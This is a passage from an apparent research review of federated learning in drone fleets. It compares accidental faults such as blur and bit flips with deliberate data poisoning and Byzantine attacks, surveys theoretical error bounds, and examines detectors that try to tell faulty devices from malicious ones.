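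This result doesn't show how training on foggy images would affect the shared model. A drone in fog may misread the scene until the fog clears, while the rest of the fleet is unaffected. Training on those images may have a quite different effect. The fleet that Fang and colleagues trained on distorted images still did well on clean ones.

Most random bit flips in a trained model do little damage. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) tested 19,800 single flips in networks that divide images into regions, and most had a negligible effect. The damage depends partly on the network's size. In *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024), Baldi, Campos and colleagues found that flipping any weight bit made a small network worse, but that only 6% of the weight bits mattered in a larger one.

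Encryption can remove a network's tolerance of bit flips. In *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults* (2025), one bit flip reduced the accuracy of a network running on encrypted data to about 10%, no better than chance, while the unencrypted network stayed at about 90%.

Deliberate bit flips do much more damage than random ones. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an attack that used RowHammer to cut accuracy by up to 99% without knowledge of the model. The physical fault is the same in both cases, but an attacker can keep trying to flip the few bits that most affect accuracy.

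### Comparing the results

The table gives the main training results, which use ordinary averaging unless the row lists another aggregator. It omits the *FRL-FI* losses, which Wan and colleagues show only in graphs.

| Source | Corruption | Devices corrupted | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Funk and colleagues | Blur and low contrast (accident) | 15 of 20 | Satellite images | 94.7% | 67.4% |
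| Huang and colleagues | Wrong labels (accident) | 7 of 15 | Camera traps | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.86 |
| Huang and colleagues | Learning rate too high (accident) | 1 of 6 | Camera traps | AUROC 0.88 | AUROC 0.5 or less |
| Nijsink and colleagues | Neutron beam, four-hour runs | 1 chip, no averaging | Digits | About 82% | Sharp drop in 2 of 6 runs |
| Ben Chaabene | Flipped labels | 1 of 3 | Model cars | 93.7% | 73.9% |
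| Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues | Attack data passed off as normal | 1 of 12 | Radio sensors | Not stated | F1 below 70% |
| Mouri and colleagues | XFED | 10 of 50 | CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 10.0% |
| Mouri and colleagues | XFED against the median | 10 of 50 | CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| Mouri and colleagues | Coordinated small shift | 10 of 50 | CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 47.6% |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | Backdoor | 1 of 200, every tenth round | Four image sets | Clean baseline | Close to baseline |

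The scores are on different scales. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy on ordinary images also can't reveal a backdoor. The timing of the measurement can matter even more. Mouri and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last tenth of training, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues used the highest accuracy at any point, which hides any later collapse in accuracy.

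How data is distributed across devices also affects the result, as it did when Peng and colleagues flipped labels. Mouri and colleagues distributed the CIFAR-10 data evenly, which may not resemble a real drone fleet. The share of corrupted devices ranges from one in 200 to three in four across studies, and researchers who design an attack have an incentive to choose settings in which it works well.

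### Which factor best predicts the harm

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Under ordinary averaging, they suggest that faults do more damage when they affect more of a message or more devices. In the camera-trap tests, both faults were accidents, but the wrong learning rate affected the whole message and did far more damage than the wrong labels. The greater harm from server faults in *FRL-FI* also fits this pattern, because these faults reach every device at once.

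An attacker's reach only limits the harm they can do, and a robust aggregator can change which attacks do the most damage. In the radio-sensor tests, median aggregation withstood six malicious devices among 18 when they sent crude false updates, but it did worse against a few devices that trained on false data. The crude updates were easier to recognise as outliers.

The next factor is persistence. The effect of a single burst of flips faded with further training, and Ben Chaabene's malicious car did 8.4 points more damage when it took part more regularly. XFED also relies on persistence, since each push is small and the damage builds up over many rounds. A drone with a permanently defocused lens may therefore do more harm than one that has a single severe memory fault early in training.

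Whether the cause was an accident or an attack is a weaker guide to the damage. Attacks have the worst outcomes because an attacker can choose the worst bit, the worst moment and the largest change that will pass inspection. But an accident can do as much damage. Prakash and colleagues assume that an honest device with failing hardware may send any list of numbers. Knowing only that somebody tampered with a device gives little idea of the damage, which ranges from a few mislabelled circles to a model that does no better than chance.

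Coordination, in the sense of communication between attackers, is the weakest predictor of damage. XFED's attackers don't communicate, yet it did more damage than the coordinated small shift under plain averaging and about the same under Multi-Krum. Its devices run the same malicious program, so their updates probably shift the model in similar directions and add up. Accidental faults can do the same, as the blurred cameras in the satellite test did.

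## Whether corrupting the data is weaker than corrupting the update

A drone with a blurred lens corrupts only its data, while an attacker who hijacks a drone can send any message. In the camera-trap tests, a fault that affected the whole message did far more damage than wrong labels. But a test measures only the effect of one particular fault or attack, and a mild result may mean that nobody tried the worst possible images. Theorems can compare the worst damage that each kind of corruption could do.

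Data poisoning can't be the stronger threat, because a device that can send any update can also send the one it would have computed from false data. Theorists have found that the freedom to send any update adds little to the error that remains after long training, but can make a model perform worse on new data.

### The error that training cannot remove

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against arbitrary messages is overkill for a fleet whose only problem is bad data. Suppose that $f$ of $n$ devices are corrupted, with $f$ below $n/2$. Let $Q(w)$ be the average loss of the honest devices under model $w$, and $Q^*$ its lowest possible value. The error is $Q(w)-Q^*$. The theorems rest on four assumptions:

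- Smoothness: when the model changes by some distance, no device's gradient changes by more than $L$ times that distance.
- Slope: $\lVert\nabla Q(w)\rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\,(Q(w)-Q^*)$ for some $\mu>0$. Wherever the loss is above its minimum, there is a slope to follow, so training can't get stuck on a plateau. Deep networks need not satisfy this.
- Sampling noise: within an honest device, the gradient from one random sample differs from the device's average gradient by a squared distance of at most $\sigma^2$ on average.
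- Heterogeneity: across the honest devices, a device's average gradient differs from the fleet's by a squared distance of at most $\zeta^2$ on average.

If $f$ devices have false data, no method in which devices compute their messages from gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

"Order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose ten drones estimate what percentage of a district is under water, and two of them are corrupted:

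1. Eight drones record 0% and two record 40%.
2. In one situation, the two drones that recorded 40% mistook glare for water. The eight honest drones agree, and the right answer is 0.
3. In the other, two of the drones that recorded 0% have cameras that miss water. The honest drones are the other six zeros and the two 40s, so the right answer is their mean, 10.
4. Every drone follows the training program in both situations, so the server receives the same messages and gives the same answer.
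5. The best compromise is 5, which is wrong by 5 either way. Any other answer does worse in one of the two situations.

A similar argument gave the earlier lower bound on $\kappa$, but there the corrupted drones could send anything. Here no drone forges a message, but false data are enough because the server doesn't know which drones to believe. The argument might not apply to a server with trustworthy data of its own.

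The general proof uses the loss $\frac{\mu}{4}(w-x)^2$ for a reading $x$. It places the $f$ dissenting devices at a distance of $\frac{2\zeta}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{f}}$ from the rest, so the two right answers are $\frac{2\zeta}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}$ apart. The midpoint misses each by half of that. Putting this miss into the loss gives an error of

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{4\mu}.$$

Farhadkhani and colleagues then showed that a known method reaches this order even when the corrupted devices send arbitrary messages. Each device sends a running average of its gradients, and the server takes a trimmed mean, dropping the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values. In long runs, the steps shrink during the second half of training. The guarantee requires the share of corrupted devices to stay below one half by some margin.

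This is good evidence for the worst-case view. Defending a fleet against arbitrary messages gives a guarantee of the same order as the best one available against bad data alone. But the constants differ widely. With one corrupted drone in ten, the lower bound is $0.028\,\zeta^2/\mu$ and the trimmed mean's guarantee after unlimited training is $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$, about 137 times as much. So data poisoning could be many times milder than a Byzantine failure without contradicting either theorem.

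Corruption also slows training. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the unavoidable error, a fleet needs a number of rounds of at least the order of

$$\frac{1+f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\varepsilon}+\frac{L}{\mu}\log\frac{Q_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where $Q_0$ is the error at the start. In a fleet with no corruption, doubling the number of drones halves the first term. If a tenth of the drones are corrupted, the factor $(1+f)/n$ is 0.2 for ten drones and 0.11 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.1. Beyond a certain size, extra drones hardly speed up training. The trimmed mean's guarantee has an additional factor of $L/\mu$ in the first term, which Farhadkhani and colleagues suspect is unavoidable for this class of losses.

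### One ruined drone or a few bad pictures on each

A fogged lens may ruin all of one drone's pictures, while passing glare may ruin a few on every drone. Farhadkhani and colleagues covered both by supposing that $f$ devices have wholly corrupted data and that $b$ of the $m$ samples on each of the others are also bad. The best achievable error is then of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n}+\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

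Suppose ten drones hold 100 pictures each, and 100 of the 1,000 pictures are bad. If one drone holds all the bad pictures, the error is on the order of $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$. If every drone holds ten, it is on the order of $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$. Concentrating the bad pictures in one drone is therefore worse when the data varies more between drones than within a single drone.

Farhadkhani and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because data in real fleets are often very uneven. But they didn't measure $\zeta$ and $\sigma$ in a real fleet, and pictures from one flight can vary a lot. If all the drones photograph the same kind of terrain, $\zeta$ is close to zero and the order reverses. One ruined drone then mainly slows training, since the server can detect that its updates differ from the others, while bad pictures on every drone leave a lasting error.

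The FedNS experiments are consistent with the theorem, since accuracy fell much more when a faulty device had no good images left. They aren't a clean test of it, because the total number of distorted images also rose.

To reach the best possible error, the drone has to compute a separate gradient for each picture, drop the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values for every parameter, and average the rest. The server then trims again across drones. This is a lot of computation for a small aircraft, and someone has to choose $b$ without knowing how many pictures are bad.

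### Performance on new pictures

A model can do well on the pictures it trained on and badly on new ones. The difference between the two losses is called the generalisation error. Boudou and colleagues proved that corrupting the data and corrupting the update do differ in their effect on this error.

Their analysis uses uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single sample. Take two collections of honest data, $S$ and $S'$, that differ in one picture, and let $w_S$ and $w_{S'}$ be the models that result from training on each. The training method is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair,

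$$\sup_z\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w_S;z)-\ell(w_{S'};z)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

If swapping one training picture never changes the expected loss on any test picture $z$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the average generalisation error is also at most $\varepsilon$. A model that changes a lot when one training picture changes has learned something about that picture that may not hold for others.

The main results assume that the loss is convex and smooth and that no sample, true or false, can produce a gradient longer than $C$. The devices take one gradient step of size $\gamma$ in each of $T$ rounds. The server uses the rule that averages the $n-f$ updates with the smallest spread, which is too slow to compute for large fleets.

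Under data poisoning, corruption adds at most

$$2\gamma C^2T\cdot\frac{f}{n-f}$$

to $\varepsilon$, and some false datasets do cause harm of this order. Under Byzantine failures, when at least a third of the devices are corrupted, the addition can reach the order of

$$\gamma C^2T\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}.$$

With eight of 20 devices corrupted, the two fractions are $8/12=0.67$ and $\sqrt{8/4}=1.41$. These figures omit the constants, which narrow the gap. The last two columns of the table include the constants, in units of $\gamma C^2T$, but leave out a small term that shrinks as each device collects more samples.

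| Corrupted devices out of 20 | $\frac{f}{n-f}$ | $\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$ | Most that data poisoning can add | Amount a Byzantine attack can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 2.12 | 1.64 | 2.06 |

With the constants included, the proved gap in a fleet of this size is between about 26% and 43%. It becomes much larger in big fleets where almost half the devices are corrupted, because $n-2f$ is then much smaller than $f$.

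### Why it matters that an attacker can react

The Byzantine attack in the proof depends on watching the other devices. Suppose the 20 drones train a model with one parameter and honest updates lie between −1 and 1. Six honest drones send 1 and six send −1, so the honest mean is 0. The other eight drones are malicious and can see every message:

1. The eight attackers send 2.06. The rule has to average twelve updates, and the twelve with the smallest spread are the attackers' eight and four of the honest 1s. Their mean is 1.71.
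2. Now repeat the training with one picture changed on one of the drones that sent 1, so that its update is slightly below 1.
3. The attackers notice and send an enormous number instead. The rule discards them and averages the twelve honest drones, which gives almost exactly 0.

Changing one honest participant's picture now determines whether the model moves by 1.71 step sizes per round or barely moves. If the attackers sent 2.06 every time, they would damage the model equally in both runs, and the changed picture would make almost no difference. This damage would appear as error on the training data.

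Attackers who can react change the result more here than data fixed in advance can, even if they send only values within the honest range. If they send 1 in the first run and −1 in the second, the rule returns 1 and −1, a difference of 2. Data fixed in advance can cause a difference of at most 1.33. Oversized messages become more important as the corrupted share approaches one half, because an average of values between −1 and 1 can never change by more than 2.

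Fixed false data can still make a robust aggregator unstable by creating a near tie. Suppose three drones send 0, −1 and 0.99, and the rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, to get about 0.5. The first drone's update is itself an average over ten pictures. If one picture's contribution changes from 0 to −1, that update becomes −0.1. The closest pair is now −0.1 and −1, with a mean of −0.55, so the model moves in the opposite direction. In a larger fleet, one changed picture can make the rule replace up to $f$ of the $n-f$ devices it averages, which gives the fraction $f/(n-f)$.

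An earlier theorem also suggests that the attacker's ability to react matters. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that false data can do as much harm as forged gradients if the forged gradients settle at a fixed value. The attacker works out which local model would produce that value, then invents enough data to make honest training arrive at that model. The proof covers convex losses in systems where each device keeps a personal model alongside the shared one. It doesn't cover attackers who keep changing their messages in response to others, or servers that use a robust aggregator such as the trimmed mean.

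In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) let the data poisoner react during training. In every round, the attacker chooses a harmful gradient and then searches for images that would produce a similar one. On neural networks, these images were less effective overall than forged gradients, but in the worst cases they too made the model useless. A small colour image has 3,072 adjustable values and a network usually has far more parameters, so there are many gradients that no image can produce. The attacker also needs the current model, which every drone in a fleet receives anyway.

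For a drone fleet, it therefore matters whether an attacker can change the images during training. An attacker who plants mislabelled images before a flight has fixed the data in advance, but one who controls the camera feed and can read the model can choose new images every round. The data-poisoning bound of Boudou and colleagues doesn't cover the second case.

### Fewer than a third corrupted

Most fleet operators hope that far fewer than a third of their devices are corrupted, and the theory is incomplete in that range. The upper bound on the penalty for Byzantine failures is still of the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$, but the worst attack that Boudou and colleagues could prove causes a penalty of the order of $f/(n-2f)$. With two corrupted devices in 20, these expressions equal 0.33 and 0.125, and the one for data poisoning equals 0.11. The true penalty for Byzantine failures could be close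 to either of the first two.

They conjecture that the lower figure is right for this aggregator with full gradients. When fewer than a third of the drones are corrupted, the rule has to select honest drones from both sides, which limits how far the attackers can push before the rule discards them. If the conjecture holds, data poisoning and Byzantine failures differ by no more than a constant factor in this range.

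The experiments suggest that there is a difference. They simulated 15 devices with one sample each for five rounds and varied the number of corrupted devices from one to seven. The generalisation error under data poisoning closely matched the theoretical maximum. The Byzantine attack caused substantially more error at every level, including when fewer than a third of the devices (one to four) were corrupted. However, the simulations used the same artificial one-parameter problem as the proofs and placed the attackers where they could do the most harm. They show that the worst case can occur, but not how often anything like it happens with photographs.

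Boudou and colleagues also cite earlier tests on real datasets, in which forged updates usually reduced test accuracy more than flipped labels did. Those tests fit the theory but can't confirm it, because attackers can probably corrupt data in much more harmful ways than flipping labels.

For neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, they compared only upper bounds. The bound is smaller for data poisoning, but this doesn't prove that the actual harm differs. They expect similar results when devices take several local steps per round, as in federated averaging, but haven't proved it.

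### How the results fit together

The two main results differ partly because they describe different ways of collecting data. In the central theorems of Farhadkhani et al. (2024), an honest device draws a fresh sample at every step, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. In the 2026 analysis, each device reuses the same $m$ samples. A drone that trains once on each new picture is closer to the first case, and one that trains repeatedly on stored survey images is closer to the second.

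They also measure different properties of training. The remaining error depends on how well the server estimates the right direction in each round, and false data can distort that estimate about as much as a forged message can. Stability depends on how far two whole training runs drift apart, and false data does less harm there because the poisoned updates are still gradients of a smooth loss on fixed data.

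Peng and colleagues' theorem that plain averaging can beat robust aggregators when labels are false seems harder to reconcile with the finding that the trimmed mean is as good as any rule against bad data. The difference comes from how far false data can move a gradient. In the flooding example, the gradient is $\frac{\mu}{2}(w-x)$, so a device that can record any number $x$ can produce any gradient, and the plain mean has no protection against it. Peng and colleagues assume that a corrupted device's gradient stays within a distance $A$ of the honest average, and they proved that this holds for false labels in a simple image classifier.

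When $A$ is at least as large as $\xi$, the greatest distance of any honest device from the average, their lower bound on the squared gradient is of the order of $(f/n)^2\xi^2$. This matches a bound proportional to $(f/n)\zeta^2$ if about $f$ honest devices differ from the average by $\xi$ and the rest agree, because $\zeta^2$ is an average and is then roughly $(f/n)\xi^2$. When $A$ is smaller than $\xi$, the plain mean's guarantee falls to the order of $(f/n)^2A^2$, which is lower than any method can achieve when data corruption is unlimited. The trimmed mean is therefore a safe choice when sensors can report anything, but the plain mean can be better when something limits the damage.

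Plain averaging also has an advantage in stability under data poisoning. It always uses all $n$ devices, and the false data are the same in both training runs, so one changed picture affects only one of the $nm$ samples in the average. In the setting of Boudou and colleagues, this gives a bound of

$$\frac{2\gamma C^2T}{nm},$$

which doesn't depend on $f$. With 20 drones and 100 pictures each, that is 0.001 in the units of the table, compared with up to 1.33 for the robust rule with eight corrupted drones. The penalty of $f/(n-f)$ comes from the robust rule switching between groups of devices. Boudou and colleagues know of no robust aggregator that avoids this kind of instability, and whether one exists is an open question.

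When attackers corrupt only the data, the mean includes the false data in both runs, so the model can be stable but still wrong, and the harm appears as training error. Under Byzantine failures, the mean also loses its stability, because a single attacker who reacts to one changed picture can move it any distance.

### Where blur and bit flips belong

All these bounds for data poisoning are for the worst possible data. In the analysis by Boudou and colleagues, the poisoner knows how every honest device's data are distributed and designs a dataset to exploit it. A blurred lens, by contrast, removes the same detail from every picture, whether or not that does much harm. The lower bounds show that some fleet with some false data must have a certain error, but they are little help in predicting the error of a particular fleet with dirty cameras.

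A bit flip in a finished update falls outside the data-poisoning model, even if it is accidental. An operator who relies on the theorem in favour of averaging therefore has to rule out memory faults as well as hijackers, or catch their effects before averaging the updates.

The Byzantine bounds are as pessimistic about random flips as the data-poisoning bounds are about blur. A flip can produce an enormous value, but it can't respond to what the other drones send. Under the smallest-spread rule, the attackers in the proof send enormous values when they want the server to ignore them, so the server would ignore such a flip too, although the same flip would wreck a plain mean.

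The theorems also cover only attacks that worsen the model's overall performance. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged, so neither the 2024 nor the 2026 bounds show whether false data can plant a backdoor as easily as forged updates can.

Boudou and colleagues suggest a way to prevent devices from corrupting updates directly, which would leave only the milder threat of corrupted data. A device would commit to its dataset before training and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each update. This cryptographic proof would show that the device computed the update from that dataset, without revealing any of the pictures. A forged update would fail the check, as would one damaged by a bit flip after the calculation, but an update correctly computed from pictures taken through a muddy lens would pass. They didn't build such a system, and committing to a dataset in advance is awkward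 for a drone that keeps taking new pictures.

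## Whether the updates reveal the source of the corruption

A server can detect that a device is corrupted using only a measure of how unusual its update is, but to establish the cause it needs evidence that differs between, for example, a dirty lens and a hijacked drone. Researchers have made much more progress on detection than on identifying the source, and few of their tests include both faults and attacks.

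### Angles between updates

*ASMR*, which researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt presented in 2024 and posted online in 2025, finds corrupted devices by the direction of their updates. It assumes that honest devices pull the model in similar directions. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It scales all $n$ updates to the same length, so that only their directions count.
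2. For every pair, it computes the cosine distance $d$, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions.
3. It gives each device $p$ a density, the inverse of its average distance to the others:
$$\text{rd}(p) = \left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o\neq p} d(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$
4. It compares the other devices' densities with that of $p$ to get an outlier score:
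$$\text{OF}(p) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o\neq p}\frac{\text{rd}(o)}{\text{rd}(p)}$$
5. It sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbouring ones and excludes every device above the gap.

Suppose the updates from seven honest devices are 0.1 apart, while those from three corrupted devices are 1 away from every other update. The honest devices score 0.80 and the corrupted ones 2.17, so the server sets its cutoff between the two scores. It doesn't need to know how many devices are corrupted. The method can even work with seven corrupted devices, which then score 1.08, and three honest ones, which score 0.84. But this requires the corrupted updates to differ from one another. Seven drones with the same fogged lenses might send updates similar enough to get the three honest drones excluded.

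In the tests, ten simulated devices learned to sort photographs of colorectal cancer slides into nine tissue classes. Malicious devices reversed their updates or added random noise to them. Faulty devices trained on images with artefacts, such as grease spots and stray blood cells. With three corrupted devices and no defence, reversed updates reduced the model to guessing, while the accidental artefacts lowered its performance by 50–60%, more than the 20–30% caused by malicious noise.

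The researchers compared their method with Multi-Krum, which they set to exclude three devices per round. In half of the tests exactly three devices were corrupted. In the others, four devices each misbehaved with a probability of 75% per round. The appendix gives these averages, in per cent:

| Corruption | Number per round | ASMR: caught | ASMR: sound updates flagged | ASMR: accuracy | Multi-Krum: caught | Multi-Krum: accuracy |
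|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 100 | 0.1 | 92.4 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Reversed updates | 3 | 100 | 0 | 93.2 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Artefacts | 3 | 100 | 0 | 93.1 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Mixture | 3 | 95.6 | 0.6 | 90.0 | 100 | 92.8 |
| Noise | varies | 100 | 2.4 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 90.2 |
| Reversed updates | varies | 100 | 0 | 93.1 | 87.7 | 13.8 |
| Artefacts | varies | 100 | 0 | 93.4 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| Mixture | varies | 98.0 | 4.0 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 79.8 |

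Multi-Krum was 2.8 points more accurate on the mixture when it excluded the right number of devices, but fell 10.3 points behind when the number of corrupted devices varied between rounds. All four unreliable devices send corrupted updates in about 32% of rounds ($0.75^4$). A rule that excludes three then lets one through, and a few reversed updates were enough to ruin the model.

*ASMR* gives the same flag to a device with greasy slides and one that reverses its updates, and excludes both. But different corruptions seem to leave different traces. When three devices were corrupted, a clustering method in the same tests caught every reversed update and every device with artefacts, but only about half of the noisy ones. Running the two detectors side by side might distinguish noise from artefacts, but it would not show whether somebody had added the noise on purpose.

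The researchers divided these medical images evenly among the devices, so honest updates naturally pointed the same way. Updates from a drone over rare terrain would match the others less closely. The rule as described also cuts at the largest gap, and some gap is always the largest, so it would exclude at least one device in nearly every round even if all were sound.

### A detector with a category for faults

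Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, tried to make the distinction that most detectors leave out. Their system, MUD-HoG, sorts devices into normal, malicious and unreliable, where an unreliable device is an honest one with some blurred or low-resolution images. For each device, the server keeps a short history, the average of its last few updates, and a long history, the sum of all of them. It then works by elimination:

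1. A device whose short history points well away from that of the median device is probably reversing its updates.
2. Among the rest, the server clusters the short histories. Devices that add noise to their updates and devices with poor images both end up far from the normal ones.
3. The server separates these two groups at the largest gap in distance, on the assumption that attackers deviate further than faulty devices.
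4. It looks for devices that relabel particular classes, whose updates resemble one another because they share a goal.
5. It excludes the malicious devices and keeps the unreliable ones at a reduced weight.

Gupta and colleagues tested four kinds of attack and the poor images together. They reported that MUD-HoG lost about one point of accuracy when up to 47.5% of devices were malicious, and could detect unreliable devices when they made up as much as 10% of the fleet.

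Step 3 is the weak point. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that its boundary is not clear-cut, so they process those devices further. An attacker who adds less noise could still pass for a drone with a bad camera. The server would then give the attacker's updates less weight, which is better than full weight, but it would not exclude them as the operator intended.

### Losses, reputations and image summaries

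A server can also watch how a device changes over time. In Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, the signal is the training loss $\ell_t$ that a device reports in round $t$. The server computes

$$\frac{|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}}$$

and flags the device if this is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. A flagged device has less weight for several rounds and then recovers if it behaves normally.

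One of the five devices in the test reported false losses. Accuracy on handwritten digits reached 84%, compared with 41% under plain averaging. That comparison is hard to interpret, because plain averaging ignores reported losses and a false report alone could not have harmed it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test faulty devices. A lens that fogs up in flight would make the loss jump, but so would a move from farmland to a harbour. A lens that was out of focus from the start might produce an ordinary loss trend.

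*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each device a reputation score based on three signals: whether its updates keep the direction of its earlier ones, how far they are from other devices' updates, and how regularly and punctually they arrive. The score rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. By that rule alone, a device loses reputation over time if more than a quarter of its rounds look suspicious, whether the cause is an intermittent attacker or a loose cable. A device with a permanently scratched lens might score well for consistency, because the scratch corrupts every update in much the same way.

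The result tables in *FLARE* cover only attacks. Noisy but honest devices appear in an illustrative graph, where their reputation dips and recovers, so *FLARE* does not measure how often the system mistakes them for attackers.

Both methods infer the quality of the data indirectly. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, had each device describe its images directly, once, before training:

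1. The device finds the main patterns of variation in its images and combines them into one representative picture.
2. It measures how much detail the picture has at different scales and orientations, using short waves called wavelets. An alternative version uses a Fourier transform, which splits the picture into frequencies.
3. It sends the result to the server. In the wavelet version, this is only 16 numbers.
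4. The server passes them to a detector that it has trained on public images, some of which it blurred or covered with noise itself.

With 40 of 100 devices corrupted, the wavelet version detected 93% of them on CIFAR-10, and 98% of the devices it flagged were corrupted. On clothing images, it detected only 58%. Excluding the flagged devices raised the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 48.7% to 49.6%. A fleet with no corrupted devices reached 50.3%, so the corruption had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

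In plots of the summaries, blurred, noisy and clean devices formed separate groups. Knowing a device's group would help a technician decide whether to check the focus or the image sensor. But the detector labels devices only as benign or malicious. Licciardi and colleagues call every blurred or noisy device an attacker, although they chose these distortions because real sensor faults commonly cause them. A hijacked drone could also evade the check by sending a summary of clean images and training on others.

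A follow-up, Licciardi (2026), in *WASA*, goes further towards pure detection. Its detector learns only what clean data look like and scores any departure from them, so it can catch a fault that nobody simulated. The server can select a suspect contributor less often instead of always excluding it.

### Detectors that researchers tested only on attacks

Several recent detectors were tested without any faults, so their results provide no evidence about how they handle them. *FLAegis* (2025) turns updates into sequences of symbols, clusters them, and tests this method against five poisoning attacks. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) combines outlier scores with each model's loss on separate test data, but tests only one attack, which relabels a single class. Its trust score also rises with the size of a device's update, so a malicious device can exploit it in the same way as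 gradient-norm clustering.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has every device include a small set of clean images from the server in its training. A properly trained model should be confident about those images, so the server labels a model malicious if it is not and benign if it is. A model damaged by a processor fault during training would probably be labelled malicious, whereas one from a drone with a blurred lens might pass because it had also trained on the server's clean images.

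Noise can also lead a detector to flag honest devices as malicious. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) includes a test with no attackers, so every flag was a false alarm. As the noise level rose from 0 to 2, the detection accuracy of the paper's best method fell from 100% to 89%, and that of FLTrust, an earlier defence, fell from 82% to 70%.

*Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) tests both problems, but in separate experiments. In one, 30% of devices have wrong labels or noisy inputs, and in another, 20% are malicious. These experiments measure how well the method copes with each problem, but they can't show whether it would confuse the two when both occur in the same fleet.

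### Correcting the labels of every suspect

One way around the problem is to give faulty and malicious devices the same remedy. Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, in *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils* (2026), did this for 100 simulated phones that learn to recognise harmful Android apps. Honest users sometimes mislabel an app, while malicious devices reverse every label. The system, Fed-RoSeC, first groups devices by the distances between their updates and then corrects labels:

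1. The server retrains the model using only the devices it considers honest.
2. Each suspect device checks its own examples against that model and finds those with unusually high loss.
3. It replaces the most doubtful labels with the model's predictions.
4. Once its data look clean enough, it rejoins the training. Devices that never reach that point finally take all their labels from the model.

In three representative runs that started with 20%, 55% and 76% of all labels wrong, this brought the share below 10%. An earlier correction method, FedCorr, made the labels worse in the two harder runs because it followed the wrong majority.

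Augello and colleagues modelled careless and malicious devices separately and varied the number of each. Their results also show how the two can merge. If a careless device has a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels wrong, its average gradient is roughly

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,\bar g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient with correct labels and $\bar g$ the gradient with all of them reversed. A malicious device sends $\bar g$. Careless devices with 10–20% wrong labels ended up in clusters with honest ones, and those with very high rates ended up with the attackers, although the underlying distances still differed somewhat.

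Because careless users and attackers get the same remedy, mistaking a careless user for an attacker does less harm. The user gets corrected labels and returns to training. However, the correction runs on the suspect device, so a malicious device could ignore the instruction, or pretend to comply and reverse the labels again.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Signal | Faults in the tests | Attacks in the tests | Separate verdicts for faults and attacks |
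|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ASMR* | Angles between updates | Image artefacts | Noise, reversed updates | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | History of updates | Poor images | Noise, reversed updates, false labels | Yes |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Reported losses | None | False loss reports | No |
| Younesi and colleagues | Direction, distance and timing | None | Six kinds | No |
| Licciardi and colleagues | Summary of the images | Blur and noise, under the name of attacks | The same, and blacked-out blocks | No |
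| Augello and colleagues | Distances between updates | Some labels wrong | All labels reversed | Partly, and both get the same remedy |

### When an attacker imitates a fault

Even the best detector cannot always tell an attack from a fault from the updates alone. Suppose someone hijacks a drone, uses software to blur its photographs exactly as a defocused lens would, and lets it train as usual. A device with data $D$ sends the update $A(w, D)$, so if the blurred photographs match those of a faulty drone, the two updates also match, apart from random differences due to factors such as the order of the images. Those random differences have the same probability distribution for both drones.

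If a malicious drone imitates one with a defocused lens so closely that their updates follow the same distribution, any test on the updates will flag both with the same probability. A test that catches 90% of the imitators will also flag 90% of the drones with defocused lenses. Keeping a longer history doesn't help, because their histories follow the same distribution too. An operator who thought beforehand that one blurred drone in ten was malicious has no reason to change that estimate after seeing the updates.

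Real imitations are rarely perfect. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between the two kinds of update, which is the largest difference in the probability that they fall into any given set. For every possible test,

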